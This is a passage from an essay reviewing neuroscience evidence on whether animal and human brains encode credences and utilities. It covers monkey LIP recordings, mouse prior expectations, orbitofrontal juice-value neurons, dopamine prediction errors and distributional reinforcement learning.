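The same shape could raise or lower a neuron's firing rate, depending on whether the red or the green target was in the neuron's part of the visual field, so the neurons weren't just responding to particular shapes. The eventual choice didn't fully explain the activity either. When Yang and Shadlen compared only trials that ended in the same choice, firing still followed the evidence, though the effect of the choice grew towards the end. They also ruled out that intermediate rates came from mixing trials on which the monkey had provisionally chosen one target with trials on which it had provisionally chosen the other. Until the fourth shape, the neurons seemed to carry a graded quantity.

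Two other findings suggest that this quantity reflects how the monkey itself weighs the evidence. The monkeys gave some shapes slightly too much or too little weight, and the neurons' responses reflected these errors. On trials with the same evidence, chance variation in firing also correlated with variation in choice. After the first shape, one extra spike per second in a single neuron was associated with about the same change in choice as 0.1 bans of evidence, which multiplies the odds by 1.26.

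Yang and Shadlen acknowledged that the neurons could have been representing expected reward instead of probability. Both targets offered the same drink, so the target more likely to be rewarded also had the higher expected reward, and the experiment didn't vary the reward to separate the two. Yang and Shadlen also didn't know how the brain turned shapes into evidence, or whether LIP took part in this or only received the result. Icard adds that other cells might have reached the result by sampling, with LIP holding the summary.

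We need an intervention to show that activity of this kind affects the choice. Yang and Shadlen cite an earlier experiment in which weak electrical stimulation of LIP affected monkeys' decisions about moving dots. This is better evidence than a correlation, but stimulation could make the monkey more inclined to look one way without changing how likely it takes anything to be. The experiment also doesn't show that LIP is necessary, since other areas may carry the same evidence. In artificial networks, experimenters can replace one whole credence with another and check whether later predictions change to match. A comparable experiment on a monkey would set the activity in LIP to the level for 0.6 bans, then vary the remaining shapes and the sizes of the rewards. If the activity carries a credence, the monkey should choose in every case as it would if real evidence had produced that activity.

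### Uncertainty in the human visual cortex

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they mostly rely on brain scans that measure blood flow. In *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, the experimenters used a decoder to turn signals from the visual cortex into a probability distribution over directions of motion. A wider distribution meant more uncertainty. People's reports of the direction were more variable when the decoded uncertainty was higher, even after the experimenters allowed for differences between people and for some directions being harder to judge than others. The data were 157 times as likely if decoded uncertainty was related to this variability as if it wasn't. Head movements, gaze and the overall strength of the signal didn't explain the result.

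The uncertainty varied even when the stimulus stayed the same. If it had depended only on the stimulus, a person could have coped with it by a simple rule, such as "don't trust faint images", without keeping track of the quality of her own sensory information.

A correlation between decoded uncertainty and variability in people's reports doesn't show that the brain uses the uncertainty. If someone's visual system passed on only a single best guess, the decoded distribution would still be wider and her guesses more scattered on trials with noisier activity. The two would be correlated even though nothing in her brain used the distribution's width.

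The evidence is stronger if people's uncertainty affects something other than the scatter of their guesses. According to the review *Social learning across adolescence*, uncertainty decoded from sensory cortex also correlates with people's reported confidence. In *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009) let people improve their performance on a task by choosing the less uncertain of two noisy images. People did so reliably, so some measure of their uncertainty must have influenced their choices.

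Another test uses the fact that people's reports of what they see lean towards what they saw just before. Machado De Azevedo Neto (2020), in a commentary on another team's paper, *Probabilistic Representation in Human Visual Cortex Reflects Uncertainty in Serial Decisions*, describes the proposal that this happens because the brain optimally weights past and present information by their uncertainty. If the last line was at 10 degrees and the present one seems to be at 20, a person who treats them as equally good evidence about the present angle should report 15. If the present image is noisier, with twice the variance, she should report about 13. A brain that stored only best guesses couldn't adjust the weights this way.

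Other researchers have used scans to look for credences about events instead of uncertainty about images. In *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability*, people combined prior probabilities with new evidence and gave their answer on a slider. Activity in one region towards the back of the left hemisphere followed the logarithm of the odds they reported, after the researchers controlled for expected reward, planned movements and how certain people were, whichever answer they favoured. On a logarithmic scale, the final odds equal the prior odds plus the evidence, so a statistical model can't estimate the effects of all three at once. The researchers therefore searched first for regions that followed the final odds, then checked the prior and the evidence separately.

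The results also depend on which mappings researchers allow. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* compared a linear model, in which activity steadily rises or falls with probability, with a flexible one, in which activity might rise and then fall. Using the flexible model, the researchers found signals for probability in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, where they found none using the linear model. We have seen that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match almost any algorithm to a network that doesn't use it. The researchers reduced this risk by testing their model on data they had not used to fit it, but the test doesn't show whether later circuits can read a code that rises and then falls.

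### Expectations across the mouse brain

A credence should include what a creature expects before it gets any evidence. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) looked for such expectations in 242 regions of the mouse brain. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The probability that the pattern appeared on the right was either 0.2 or 0.8, and it switched without warning every 20 to 100 trials. On some trials the pattern was invisible, so the mouse could do better than chance only by using its recent experience.

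The 139 mice were right on 58.7% of the invisible trials. Even an ideal observer that worked out the probability of each side from all past trials, then chose each side with that probability, would be right on only about 61.1%.

The mice also combined their expectations with what they saw roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a mouse's expectations favour the right by 4 to 1. If it sees nothing, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If it sees a vivid pattern that favours the left by 1,000 to 1, the odds become 250 to 1 for the left, so its expectations hardly matter. Likewise, the mice's expectations had a large effect when the pattern was invisible and almost none when it was vivid. Findling and colleagues argue that a habit of turning the wheel one way would have affected all trials equally.

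They then tried to predict the ideal observer's expectation from neural activity just before each trial. They succeeded in 73 of the 242 regions, or about 30%. When they combined these recordings with images of activity across the surface of the cortex and used a stricter statistical test, the figure was 24%. The regions included the primary visual cortex and the structure that relays signals to it from the eyes, as well as areas that control movement. When the decoded expectation favoured the right more strongly, the mice were more likely to choose the right on trials with no visible stimulus.

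An animal that expects something on the right may lean or look that way, and its brain may register the posture. The researchers could predict the ideal expectation from videos of the mice in 38% of the sessions they tested. But when they subtracted the part they could predict from the videos, they could still decode the rest from neural activity. Eye movements didn't account for the signals in visual areas either.

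Most mice seemed to base their expectation on a weighted average of their own recent *actions*, with the influence of each action fading over about five trials, which isn't quite ideal. Suppose a mouse turns the wheel as though the pattern were on the right and hears the noise that signals a mistake. It now has good evidence that the pattern was on the left, but it comes to expect the right more than before. Mice did worse on invisible trials after a mistake than after a success, and their brain activity showed the same flaw.

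This is a poor way to update a credence, yet it loses only 1.9% in performance compared with the ideal method, because the mice are usually right and their actions therefore mostly match where the patterns were. It seems more reasonable to say that the mice have credences and revise them by a slightly faulty method that takes little computation than to require exact Bayesian updating. Under that requirement, we would have to say that they had no expectations about the pattern.

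We might instead call the signal motor preparation in some regions and attention in others. Findling and colleagues reply that the label doesn't matter if the signal predicts choices and depends on several past trials in the way the mouse's expectation does. This is fair for the signal as a whole, but it leaves open which of the 73 regions contribute to the expectation. The researchers recorded activity without changing it, so some regions may only receive information about an expectation held in others. Their analysis of timing suggests that this information travels in loops between regions. If so, the expectation may not be held in any single place.

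### Is perception itself probabilistic?

*Probabilistic brains* (Pouget, Beck and colleagues, 2013) says there is strong evidence that the brain represents probability distributions and reasons with them. But philosophers and psychologists, including Ned Block and Dobromir Rahnev, have debated whether this is true of perception. Block has asked why, if perception is probabilistic, it doesn't seem that way. For example, when we look at an ambiguous drawing of a duck or a rabbit, we see one or the other and don't experience a probability for each.

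One answer is that the brain uses a sampling code. If each momentary percept is a single sample, experience is definite at every moment even though the process behind it carries a probability. For example, the duck-rabbit drawing looks like a duck, then a rabbit, then a duck again. Someone who thinks perception includes only what we experience could reply that each sample is definite and the probability lies in the mechanism that produces it. This disagreement is largely about where to draw the boundary of perception, and it does not affect whether the brain has states that carry credences.

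A more substantial disagreement is about how much information about probability reaches a decision. A single best guess isn't enough for good decisions. The mushroom in our first example was probably edible but not worth eating, and *The Hamiltonian Brain* points out that an animal rustling in the dark may call for a response even if it is probably harmless.

This argument rules out a brain that keeps only best guesses, but it doesn't show that the brain keeps a full distribution, since a best guess with a degree of confidence would also be enough. Rahnev has argued that perceptual decisions rely on much less than a full distribution.

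The two views lead to different predictions when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose someone glimpses a coloured dot, and her visual system supports probabilities of 0.4 for red, 0.3 for orange, 0.2 for pink and 0.1 for brown. She guesses red, and we tell her she is wrong. If her decision can use the whole distribution, she should say orange next, and she will be right half the time (0.3/0.6). If it can use only "red, with confidence 0.4", she will have to pick one of the other three at random and will be right a third of the time. Her visual cortex might carry all four probabilities in either case, so an experimenter who decoded them from a scan would learn little about which credences she could act on.

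Much of the evidence we have considered can't show how rich neural credences are, because it comes from decisions between two options. With two targets or two sides of a screen, one number fixes the whole distribution, as it does for the counter. Such decisions may still be the best place to look for a neural credence.

### The brain's probability and the person's

Even if later circuits use a probability, the person may not hold it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them and is almost certain that they are equal. If her visual system encodes a high probability that one line is longer, that probability isn't her credence, since she would bet heavily that the lines are equal.

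Icard distinguishes between using subjective probability to describe a whole person and using it to describe a mechanism inside her. When a doctor considers whether to prescribe penicillin, we can ask about her bets and preferences. When her visual system estimates an object's distance, it has no preferences between gambles. Icard presents his account as a theory of the probabilities inside such mechanisms, and of some everyday judgements, but doesn't claim that it covers every credence. For example, someone may be confident that a mathematical conjecture is true because experts say so, not because she can imagine more situations in which it holds.

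A neural probability is a better candidate for a person's credence the more of her behavior depends on it. The expectation in the mice combined with visual evidence, guided choices and appeared in brain regions with very different functions. A signal that only adjusted the focus of the eyes would be a much weaker candidate. Because this is a matter of degree, there may be no exact point at which a probability inside a mechanism becomes the whole creature's. A brain could also hold different probabilities for different purposes, as in the creature whose digging and walking depend on separate cells.

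We can't simply ask people what probability they assign, because their answers may depend on a few samples from an internal model. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) suggests that people estimate a probability by counting how often something comes up in a small sample and then adjusting the result. The raw proportions tend to be too extreme. If someone's internal model produces "left" 80% of the time, five samples will all be "left" about a third of the time, giving a raw estimate of 100%.

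One simple adjustment is to add one imaginary sample for and one against, which turns five out of five into 6/7, or about 86%. But this makes her answers incoherent. Suppose we ask her separately about three hiding places, exactly one of which contains the food, and in five samples the first place comes up three times and the other two come up once each. Her adjusted estimates are 4/7, 2/7 and 2/7, which add up to more than 1, even though the model she sampled from satisfies the laws of probability.

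When all five samples are "left", we could therefore call any of three numbers her credence: her model's tendency (0.8), the proportion of "left" in her sample (1), or the number she reports (6/7, about 0.86). With the counter's utilities, the break-even credence is exactly 6/7, so she would leave if she acted on the tendency, dig if she acted on the sample, and have no reason to prefer either if she acted on the report.

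The tendency is probably the best choice for most purposes, because it explains what she would do over many occasions and stays the same until new evidence arrives. But if we choose it, we have to treat the dig as a mistake. The sample better explains why she dug this time, though we would then have to say that her credence changes every time she thinks about the question.

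## Does the brain contain anything that counts as a utility?

We chose the counter's utilities to fit its thresholds, since no part of the creature stores utilities. Real brains might store them. If some neurons encoded a number for how good each outcome was, and those neurons helped to produce choices, we would have a physical reason to prefer one set of utilities to another.

A neural signal would have to meet several conditions to count as a utility:

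- *It puts unlike goods on one scale.* If a monkey likes one drop of grape juice exactly as much as three drops of apple juice, the signal should be equally strong for both.
- *It responds to risk as expected utility requires.* The signal for an even chance of two outcomes should be the average of the signals for the outcomes themselves.
- *It helps to cause choices.* If we change the signal, the animal should choose differently.

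### Grape juice and apple juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, tested whether neurons represent the value of different goods on a single scale. They let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts and used each monkey's choices to work out what the juices were worth to it. For example, if a monkey chooses one drop of grape over two of apple, chooses four of apple over one of grape, and picks each option equally often when offered one of grape or three of apple, then a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey.

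They recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The activity of 505 of them (54%) varied with what was on offer, while the activity of fewer than 5% varied with where the offers appeared or how the monkey moved to choose one. Some neurons' activity varied with the value of one particular juice on offer, and others' with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.

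The neurons that followed the chosen value are better evidence for a common scale. A neuron that fires more as the amount of grape juice rises might be tracking volume, because the juice's value rises too. But a neuron that responds equally when the monkey picks one drop of grape or three of apple can't simply be tracking volume. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, used the fact that monkeys tire of some rewards faster than others. As the monkeys consumed more, their choices shifted away from the rewards they had tired of, and orbitofrontal neurons' responses changed to match.

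The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports similar evidence from people. The same brain regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes and faces, and in one experiment activity in part of these regions tracked the rate at which people would trade money for attractive faces. But a scan averages over many neurons, so separate groups of neurons for money and faces could lie side by side in the same region.

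We can't learn much about risk from any of this. Suppose three options have values of 0, 2 and 3. Squaring these values gives 0, 4 and 9, which predict the same choices between sure things. But the two scales predict different choices between the middle option and a gamble with an even chance of the worst or best option. The gamble is worth 1.5 on the original scale, which is less than the middle option's 2, but 4.5 on the squared scale, which is more than the middle option's 4. We have to offer gambles to find out which scale is right.

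### A utility curve for juice

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. The difference is the *reward prediction error*:

error = reward received − reward predicted.

Suppose a cue signals that a monkey will get either 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres of juice, with equal chances. The predicted amount is the average, 0.25, so if 0.4 arrives, the prediction error is +0.15. A simple learner that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards what it received would then predict 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.265. If 0.1 had arrived instead, the prediction would have fallen to 0.235.

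These errors are in millilitres. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, tested whether dopamine neurons respond to errors in utility instead. They first measured a utility curve for each of two monkeys by having it choose between gambles and safe amounts of the same juice. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. The next gamble was an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml, so the safe amount that the monkey valued equally had a utility of 0.25. They repeated this with other gambles until they could draw the curve.

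For both monkeys, the curve grew steeper over small amounts and flattened over large ones, so they took risks when the amounts were small and avoided them when they were large. The curves also predicted how the monkeys would value 12 gambles that had not been used to construct them.

Stauffer and his colleagues then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the results of three gambles without having to choose. In each gamble, the larger amount was 0.15 ml more than the average.

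| Gamble | Utility curve | Response to the larger amount (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | Shallower | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | Steepest | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | Shallower | 0.6 |

The response was largest where an extra 0.15 ml added the most utility. If the neurons had been measuring volume, the three responses should have been about the same. The neurons also responded more strongly to a cue for a gamble that gave either 0.1 or 1.2 ml than to a cue for one that gave either 0.5 or 0.8 ml. Both gambles gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys valued the riskier one more.

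The results were less clear for disappointing outcomes. The neurons' overall response to the smaller amounts didn't significantly follow the curve, perhaps because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to slow down. The main tests also used only gambles with even chances, so they are better evidence that the neurons respond to a curved utility than that the neurons weight utilities correctly by probability.

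A prediction error is a difference between utilities, rather than a utility. But such differences may be all we should look for, since utility has no natural zero. If we add 5 to the utility of every amount, the predicted utility also rises by 5 and the error stays the same.

The curve depends on an assumption about the monkeys' beliefs, because a change in credences can have the same effect on choices as a change in utilities, as it did for the counter. Suppose a monkey values juice strictly by volume but has a credence of 0.6 that it will get the larger amount. It will value the first gamble at 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.76 ml, just as the real monkey did. But this monkey would take risks with large amounts too, and the real ones didn't. The curved utility explains the whole pattern much better than mistaken beliefs, which would require the monkeys to be optimistic about small gambles and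 pessimistic about large ones, even after more than 10,000 trials with each gamble.

### Many estimates of one reward

So far we have assumed that an animal has a single prediction for each cue. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues applied distributional reinforcement learning to dopamine neurons. In this theory, different neurons carry different predictions for the same cue because some learn more from good surprises and others from bad ones.

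Suppose a cue means either 2 or 8 drops, with equal chances. A neuron that learns equally from positive and negative errors settles on a prediction of 5. Another neuron changes its prediction three times as much for a positive error as for a negative error of the same size, so it settles on 6.5. At that prediction, 8 drops gives an error of +1.5, which counts three times, and 2 drops gives an error of −4.5, so the two cancel out. A neuron with the opposite bias settles on 3.5. If the cue always meant exactly 5 drops, all three neurons would settle on 5. The group's predictions can therefore distinguish a gamble from a sure thing with the same average, which a single prediction couldn't do.

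*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports this kind of diversity in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. The neurons' predictions varied with how strongly each neuron responded to positive errors compared with negative ones. The neurons also differed in how quickly they learned from the two kinds of error. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* fits a model to recordings from dopamine neurons. In the model, neurons connected to different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, differ in accuracy, and some of these groups consistently underestimate rewards.

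Our three neurons give different numbers for the gamble but the same number for a sure 5 drops, so the differences don't mean that a single outcome has several utilities. Each neuron's number is more like a biased estimate of an expected utility, so it depends on probabilities as well as on how good the outcomes are. If a neuron's prediction rises, the larger reward may have become more likely or more valuable, and we can't tell which from that neuron alone.

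It also means we can't identify the animal's expected utility without knowing how later circuits combine the estimates. A plain average of 3.5, 5 and 6.5 is 5. If the lowest estimate counts twice as much as each of the others, the average is about 4.6, and the animal will prefer a sure 5 drops to the gamble. It avoids risk even though an eighth drop is worth as much to it as a first. Part of the curve that Stauffer and colleagues measured might also come from how the brain weights its estimates rather than from how much the animal values each amount of juice.

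The brain may not always combine the estimates. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, a modelling paper from 2025, considers two pathways in the striatum, one of which learns mainly from positive errors and the other mainly from negative ones. In one version of the model, the brain adds the two pathways' values to get a single number for how good the prospect is, then uses that number to calculate a single error. In the other version, each pathway calculates an error from its own value, so the brain can learn without a single number for the prospect.

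### Changing what a monkey chooses

A signal could meet the conditions about different kinds of goods and risk without affecting choice. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested for such an effect by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex with electric current while monkeys chose between juices.

In one experiment, the two offers appeared one after the other. A strong current during either offer made the monkeys favour the other one. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, also made their choices less consistent. The region affects choice, but a monkey might turn away from an offer because the current disrupted its attention or its memory of the offer.

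The other experiment used a weaker current to raise the neurons' activity without scrambling it. Neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so the experimenters couldn't stimulate only one group. They instead relied on *range adaptation*, the tendency of neurons to adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer.

Suppose the value of juice A varies from 0 to 2 during a session and the value of juice B varies from 0 to 8. If each group of neurons uses the full range from 0 to 20 spikes per second, an extra spike per second adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.4 to the value of B. A current that adds two spikes per second to both groups then raises the value of A by 0.2 and the value of B by 0.8, so the monkey should choose B more often. If we swap the ranges, the same current should make it choose A more often.

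Ballesta and colleagues found this across 97 sessions with two monkeys. The greater the difference between the ranges, the more the current tended to shift choices towards the juice with the larger range. Neither the pair of juices offered nor the position of the electrode explained the effect. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the option they choose is worth more to them.

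Disruption or a general increase in attention wouldn't obviously make the bias depend on the range, so this is good evidence that a value signal helps cause choice. It's less clear that the signal is a utility rather than a belief. Coloured squares on a screen showed the monkey how much of each juice it would get. If the current made it expect more of both juices, and the neurons adapted to the range of amounts, its choices would shift in the same way. Varying the chances of getting the juice as well as the amount might help separate the two.

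Experiments that switch the region off have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that inactivating the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex had no effect on rats' choices, and they had earlier found the same for the outer part. Their method did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a different task known to depend on the middle part, so the method was not simply failing. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, inactivated the outer part in mice, the relative values of two juices changed erratically and the mice's choices became less consistent.

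One possible explanation is that the brain has more than one copy of the signal. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several other regions that represent subjective value, and interfering with these also influences decisions. Another is that the orbitofrontal cortex has a different function. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need it for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced, and they consider whether it mainly makes predictions. If so, it may contribute something closer to beliefs than to utilities.

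### Choosing without a scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses utilities to make choices, though they accept that it can calculate values on a common scale when it has to.

The brain doesn't have to choose by giving each option an overall value. Someone deciding between two flats could compare the rents, take the cheaper one if the difference is large, and otherwise compare sizes. Rules like this also explain some of the ways people's choices depart from expected utility, such as the Allais paradox.

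Hayden and Niv's example of a bee swarm shows how neural recordings could mislead us about whether the brain computes values. About 20 features of a nest site matter to the swarm, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. It then signals how good the site seemed, and scouts for different sites compete to recruit more bees. An observer would find signals that correlate with each site's value, although no bee works out that value and the swarm never compares the total values of two sites.

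Similarly, experimenters infer an animal's values from its choices, so anything that affects those choices, such as attention or how vigorously the animal moves, will correlate with value. Even a neuron that only identifies which juice is on offer might seem to carry value. If it responds to each of three juices at a random level, there is a one in three chance that its responses will steadily rise or fall with the animal's preference. This objection is weaker for experiments that also vary the amount of juice, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did, because the neuron's responses would have to match the order of many more offers by chance.

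Hayden and Niv's strongest evidence is that many value signals depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment they describe, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal is more like a preference between two options than a value for each. They also point out that when two offers appear one after the other, the response to the second reflects the difference between their values, which suggests the comparison has already taken place.

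Other recordings support a fixed scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, found neurons whose response to a juice didn't depend on which other juice was on offer. This stability would help keep preferences consistent. In the example from Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a diner chooses among lobster, steak and salmon. If each dish has one value whatever else is on the menu, she can't prefer lobster to steak, steak to salmon, and salmon to lobster.

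Range adaptation could reconcile the two sets of results. In our example with the electric current, a juice worth 2 produces 20 spikes per second when values run from 0 to 2, but only 5 when they run from 0 to 8. If later circuits didn't correct for this change, the monkey's preferences would shift whenever the range did. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't affect monkeys' preferences, so some part of the decision circuit must make this correction. An implementation function could still map this activity to utilities, but it would need to take into account the range of values at the time as well as the firing rate.

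People don't always make this correction. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to pick the one that had brought punishments. Hayden and Niv think this suggests that people had learned what to do in each situation instead of what each option was worth. But values that adapted to each situation without a later correction would give the same result. Either way, a single fixed value for each option can't explain the choice.

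The brain could learn what to do without learning values, because some learning algorithms work that way. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses one of the best actions, but we can't tell from its strengths that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

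Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test for a value signal. If neurons carry value, their response to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 ml should match their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. This test would help exclude neurons that only identify familiar images. A neuron that tracked total volume would also pass, so combining different juices would be better. For our earlier monkey, a drop of grape and three drops of apple should produce the same response as two drops of grape.

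They also suggest that the response should stay the same when we change an animal's preference without changing how much the option is worth, for example by showing the animal the option more often. This is a reasonable demand if value is separate from preference. But if utility is whatever combines with credence to produce choices, a lasting change in preference may be a change in utility, and the signal should change with it.

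### Choosing, learning and endorsing

The disagreement is partly about which quantity we are looking for. The juice experiments and the stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex are evidence about utility in the decision-theoretic sense of something that drives choice. The dopamine recordings are mainly evidence about learning, in which the brain compares a reward with its prediction and adjusts the prediction.

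These two roles can belong to different parts of the brain. If people learn as an actor-critic algorithm does, the actor chooses without using utilities, but the reward signal that trains it must still measure juice, food and effort on a common scale. Hayden and Niv accept that learning models presuppose such a scale, although they don't think it must satisfy all the requirements of economic value. So even if they are right about how we choose, the brain could still contain something like a utility that shapes our choices over months or years. In the counter, by contrast, thresholds control the choices but there is no learning signal.

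We can't infer from either role what a person would endorse. When a smoker who is trying to quit reaches for a cigarette, her brain may predict a large reward even though she wishes she didn't want it and might not enjoy it much. As *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains, "subjective value" in economics refers to what someone chooses, not to conscious pleasantness. *Economic and social values in the brain* similarly distinguishes the value we experience when we receive a reward from the values we use to anticipate and choose one.

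Experiments on monkeys choosing juice don't bear on endorsement. To find endorsement in a brain, we would have to look for something like Ku's higher-order utilities, which concern what to value. If we recorded only the signals that drive the smoker's choices and predict her rewards, we would conclude that she values the cigarette and miss her reason for throwing the packet away.
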